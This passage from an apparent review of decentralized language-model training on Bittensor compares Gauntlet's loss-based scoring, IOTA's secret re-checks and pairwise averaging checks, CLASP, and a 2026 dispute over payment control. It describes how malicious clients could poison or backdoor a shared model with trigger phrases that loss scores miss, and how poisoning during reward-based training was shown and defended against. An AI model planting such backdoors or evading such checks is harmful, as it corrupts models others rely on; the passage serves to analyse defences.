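- The scoring system may fail to detect a malicious client.
- A client may send one very damaging update before its score has had time to fall.

To reduce the damage from a single update, they rescaled each client's contribution and kept only the direction of each parameter's change in the combined update. They report that rescaling greatly reduced the influence of bad clients, but give no figures for this, and that it did not slow training in a simulation with honest clients. They rejected more elaborate robust aggregation rules because many of these slow training or require much more computation.

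Backdoors are part of the risk from undetected clients, and neither paper tests for them. A score based on average loss may not reveal a backdoor, because ordinary text hardly ever contains the phrase that triggers the error. The benchmark results would look normal for the same reason.

Trusted data helped FLTrust resist backdoors, but this doesn't directly show that it would help Gauntlet. FLTrust compares the direction of a client's update with that of an update the server computes itself, whereas Gauntlet's loss score depends only on how the client's update changes the model's loss on a sample of text. The FLTrust tests also used small image classifiers and a different kind of attack.

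There is some evidence that clients can poison a language model at a later stage of training, when it learns from rewards for its answers. On a network, clients at this stage may exchange written answers instead of updates. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) showed that malicious clients could corrupt a model through these answers. It also tested two defences, one that checks how probable an answer is under the model and one that uses another language model to judge it. The defences stopped all the attacks that targeted a particular subject area. Gauntlet scores updates, so it would need changes to cover this stage.

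Paying participants makes accurate scoring more important, because errors also send money to the wrong people. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026) cites Gauntlet as an example of how to reward useful work, but lists real-time credit assignment that withstands malicious participants as future research.

### IOTA and secretly repeated work

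Another project on Bittensor checks whether clients have done exactly the work they were given. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, describe a system that divides the model by layers, so that no client has to hold all of it. Text passes through a chain of clients, each of which runs its own layers and sends the results to the next.

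A validator picks a client at random, secretly repeats a stretch of its work and compares the results by cosine similarity. Since clients don't know when a validator is watching, they can't behave well only when they are being checked. They earn a fixed amount of credit for each piece of work, and the credit expires after a set time.

Repeating the work can in principle reveal any large departure from the protocol, including one that leaves the average loss unchanged. But it only covers the periods a validator monitors, and it has to allow small deviations because honest results also vary slightly. Quinque and colleagues acknowledge that it also removes the freedom Gauntlet gives clients to find better training methods.

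IOTA has a separate check for the step that combines updates. The clients responsible for the same layers divide the parameters into sections, one for every possible pair of clients, and both members of a pair calculate the average for their section. A client that cheats will disagree with nearly all its partners. A section is lost only if both members of the pair are faulty, so with N clients, k of them faulty, the share of sections that survive is

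1 − k(k − 1) / (N(N − 1))

With ten faulty clients among 50, this is 96%. The check verifies that clients averaged the updates correctly, but not that the updates were honest.

Quinque and colleagues also propose CLASP, which sends text along random chains of clients and looks for clients whose chains tend to have a high loss. In a simulation with 25 clients, the malicious ones stood out clearly. However, the simulation assumed that they would raise the loss by 10%, so it did not test whether CLASP can detect clients whose behaviour leaves the loss unchanged. CLASP was not part of IOTA's first release.

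### Who controls the payments

A network that selects clients through payment also depends on whoever controls the money. On 9 April 2026, a month after the Covenant-72B paper, Covenant AI, the company behind the model, left Bittensor. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026), its founder, Sam Dare, accused Steeves of keeping effective control of a network that is supposed to have no single owner. Dare alleged that Steeves had suspended payments to the company's subnets and sold large amounts of cryptocurrency to pressure it. Both men co-wrote the 2025 Gauntlet paper.

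The Block reported that Steeves responded on social media without addressing the allegations. He announced a new system in which ownership of a subnet would depend on how long its team commits its cryptocurrency. Bittensor's currency lost 15% of its value within two hours, then recovered a little. Such a fall would have reduced the value of clients' pay on any subnet, however good their updates were.

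The dispute was about money and control, and the report mentions no poisoned updates. But the dispute shows that clients have to trust more than the validators and scoring rules. One person who can stop a subnet's payments can drive away its clients without rejecting any of their updates.

Four days after Covenant AI left, Steeves had rebuilt the subnet under the name Teutonic, according to TAO Daily, a news site for the Bittensor community. The new subnet compares whole models instead of updates. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* explains that clients start from the best model so far and train it further on their own. A client's model replaces the current best only if it predicts text better by a statistically reliable margin. This prevents a lucky result from winning, but the test still measures average loss, and a single winning client now supplies the entire model.
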